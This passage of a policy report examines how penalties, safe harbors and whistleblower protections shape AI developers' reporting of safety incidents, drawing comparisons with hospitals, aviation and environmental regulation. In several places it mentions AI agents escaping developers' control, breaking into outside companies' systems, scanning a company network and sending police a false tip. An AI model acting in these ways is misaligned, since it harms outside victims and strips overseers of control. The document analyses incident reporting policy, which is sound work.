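Real companies also care about their reputation with officials, and their staff may think that victims deserve to know. Anthropic told the victims of its first three break-ins within days of identifying them, although at least two hadn't noticed the break-ins. But legislators can't count on every developer to do the same.

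### Maximum penalties and who can sue

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its Attorney General brings the cases, and private individuals cannot sue under the law. The Illinois Attorney General also enforces civil penalties against large developers.

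Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million (third row of the table). The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so a single late report would probably bring a much smaller fine. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, but only the Commission can impose the fine.

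California's penalty applies "per violation," so a company that concealed 80 critical safety incidents might in theory owe $80 million. But each incident would have to meet the law's narrow definition. State officials concluded that even the Hugging Face breach did not, so a company would face no penalty for failing to report a similar incident to California.

### Under-reporting in hospitals

Hospitals offer some evidence on how well a reporting duty works by itself. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published two studies of whether hospitals had reported harm to patients. Doctors had reviewed the medical records of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, looking for harm caused by medical care. The inspector general's staff then checked whether those cases appeared in the hospitals' internal reporting systems and in the systems that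 some states run.

The hospitals' internal systems had captured about 14% of the events. An estimated 12% of all the events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only 1% to a state, or roughly one in twelve of those they should have reported. That last figure is based on a handful of cases, so the true share could be quite different.

Most of the events that hospitals had failed to report to states were also missing from their internal systems, so the inspector general concluded that hospitals had more often failed to identify the events than neglected to report them. Staff often hadn't realised that an event was the kind they should report, and deliberate concealment was probably not the main cause.

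The inequality doesn't apply to a company that doesn't know it has anything to report. AI developers have often been in this position, as Anthropic was for about ten weeks after its model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A penalty for inadequate monitoring might have shortened that delay, because it would give companies a reason to look for incidents, but a higher fine for failing to report them would not have.

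### How aviation protects people who report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, gives pilots who report their own mistakes some immunity from punishment.

Suppose a pilot drifts away from an assigned altitude and sends NASA a report. NASA returns a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA learns about the error from radar records, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

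- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also cannot use the report itself for enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. The protection is therefore strongest for near misses and minor errors, which an authority is least likely to hear about otherwise.

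In recent years the system has received about 100,000 reports a year. Immunity probably explains much of this, but aviation also has strong unions and a long habit of discussing mistakes, and nobody has run the system without immunity for comparison.

Most of these reports come from individuals who are worried about their licences. An AI company worries more about lawsuits, which the FAA's promise does not prevent. The FAA's separate programme for airlines and other companies is a closer precedent. An airline can generally avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic might have qualified for protection over its first three break-ins, because it found them itself. OpenAI probably would not have qualified over the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face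 announced it first.

### How reports can become evidence

US courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, so a frank description of a failed safeguard can help prove negligence. An earlier report of a near miss can show that the company knew about the danger. Even if a judge excludes the report, the victim has already learned from it whom to sue and which logs to demand.

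California's case against OpenAI gives companies reasons both to disclose incidents and to keep quiet about them. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He notes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

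Bonta also accuses OpenAI of telling investigators too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Both OpenAI's admission and the gap between 80 and 27 help the state's case. If OpenAI had disclosed all the incidents promptly, Bonta would have had more material about unsafe testing and less about concealment.

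The state filed the case on 16 November 2026 and has yet to prove its allegations. OpenAI gave the figure of 80 to investigators who already had subpoenas, so the case doesn't show that California punishes companies for coming forward on their own.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua, it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can also count violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The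 older unfair competition law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the reporting penalty in SB 53.

A group of state attorneys general contends that the Hugging Face breach shows OpenAI failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI Security*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and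 seek penalties if the company violates that order.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Before advising a client to report to the force, a lawyer would reasonably ask whether the report could end up in the FTC's investigation.

### The administration's advice to ease liability

At a private White House meeting on 12 November, the force's officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The force's officials argued that the old standards for acting after a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland, writing for Bloomberg, called this a turnaround from the force's October warning.

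Accounts differ on whom the advice would protect. Eastland describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) cites an administration statement to Reuters about protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, that disclose weaknesses and attacks. *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a think-tank newsletter, also refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks and says protection would depend on their reporting voluntarily and in good faith. The difference matters because a developer that reports an AI system's escape may have caused the incident, whereas a hospital that reports an intrusion is usually a victim.

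A White House memo followed on 7 December, giving agencies a year to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the weaknesses they report.

Agencies have some discretion over which cases they pursue, so this could make companies less afraid of federal regulators. But it can't stop a state or a victim from suing, and California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting. It is also unclear whether an agency could use a report against a company after the 12-month period ends, since the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty.

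Easing liability also conflicts with the administration's other arguments. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. If liability is supposed to make developers careful, an agency that relaxes it weakens the main safeguard. It is uncertain how strong that safeguard was to begin with, because courts have few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent.

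The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protected companies that shared information about cyber threats with the government, but its status in late 2026 is unclear from press reports. Constantin wrote in November that the act would expire in December, while Stan wrote that Congress had let its protections lapse in January.

### Safe harbor designs

A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequences if the company reports an incident promptly and fully. The main designs differ in how much protection they offer.

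| Design | What the company gains | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the report | Courts and regulators cannot use the report against it | Lawsuits and enforcement based on other evidence |
| Reduce the fine | A smaller penalty, or none, for prompt disclosure and repair | Lawsuits by victims; the cost of the repair |
| Protect the company from liability for the incident | Little or no liability for the harm it reports | The cost of any repair and the bad publicity |

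CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, uses the first design for its mandatory reports. Courts cannot admit a required report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Regulators cannot base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. An organisation that stays silent until the government subpoenas it has less protection, because officials can pass its answers to prosecutors and regulators. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, this difference will give organisations a reason to report early that doesn't depend on a fine.

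Under US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that discovers a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it discloses the violation within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

Critics object that safe harbors excuse negligence. A developer could save money on monitoring, fail to stop its AI agents from breaking into a hospital's computer systems, and then avoid the consequences by reporting the incident. The hospital would have to pay for the damage, and more careful competitors would have spent money on safeguards for nothing.

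This is a strong objection to the third design but a weaker one to the first, because the law can protect the report without shielding the developer from liability for the harm. If a developer's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue using its own records and the developer's logs, but it couldn't quote the developer's report to the government. US courts already treat repairs similarly. A plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because the courts don't want to discourage repairs.

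Narrow protection may not change the decision to report. Much of the $50 million in the earlier example came from lawsuits that victims could still bring once they learned of the incident. If protecting the report reduced the cost of reporting only to $40 million, a developer facing a $1 million fine would still prefer silence unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 78%. A narrow safe harbor therefore needs to be combined with a substantial penalty for silence. Broader protection would work with a smaller penalty but would leave victims with more of the cost.

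Legislators could reasonably vary the protection with the severity of the event. Near misses have no victims to compensate, so there is little reason to punish companies for reporting them. For incidents that hurt outsiders, the law could protect the report but keep the company liable for the damage. A developer that skipped basic precautions could lose the reduction in its fine, as a pilot loses the FAA's protection for a deliberate violation.

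### Whistleblowers as a second route to discovery

Employees can reveal incidents that their company has concealed, which raises p in the inequality. California's SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of the law to the authorities, if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, such violations include a company's failure to report a critical safety incident.

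"Covered employees", a smaller group whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the company's board. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it.

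*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure reporting channel and that workplaces should post employees' rights. But its whistleblower protections have several gaps.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, who often carry out red-teaming and safety evaluations. For example, staff at Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies, might be the first to notice a problem. According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a panel convened by Governor Newsom had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, but the final law made protection harder to get after late bargaining with industry. It is also unclear which employees are "covered".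 The Institute for Law & AI thinks most people working on AI safety probably are, but courts may have to decide.

The extra protection for covered employees applies only to dangers that reach the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn the state in June 2026 that agents were using a shared message board and scanning the company's network. The company had apparently broken no reporting duty, so the engineer would have been protected only if they were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour posed a danger on that scale. Few people would risk their careers on that judgement. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with New York, whose general whistleblower law can apply to a serious danger to one person.

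The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more. The employee's report may also achieve little, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

EU law is broader in some respects. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees and, in some cases, relatives who might suffer retaliation.

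SB 53 also offers no financial reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under SB 53's penalty cap, a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, and a senior researcher at a frontier developer could easily lose more than that in salary and stock by speaking up.
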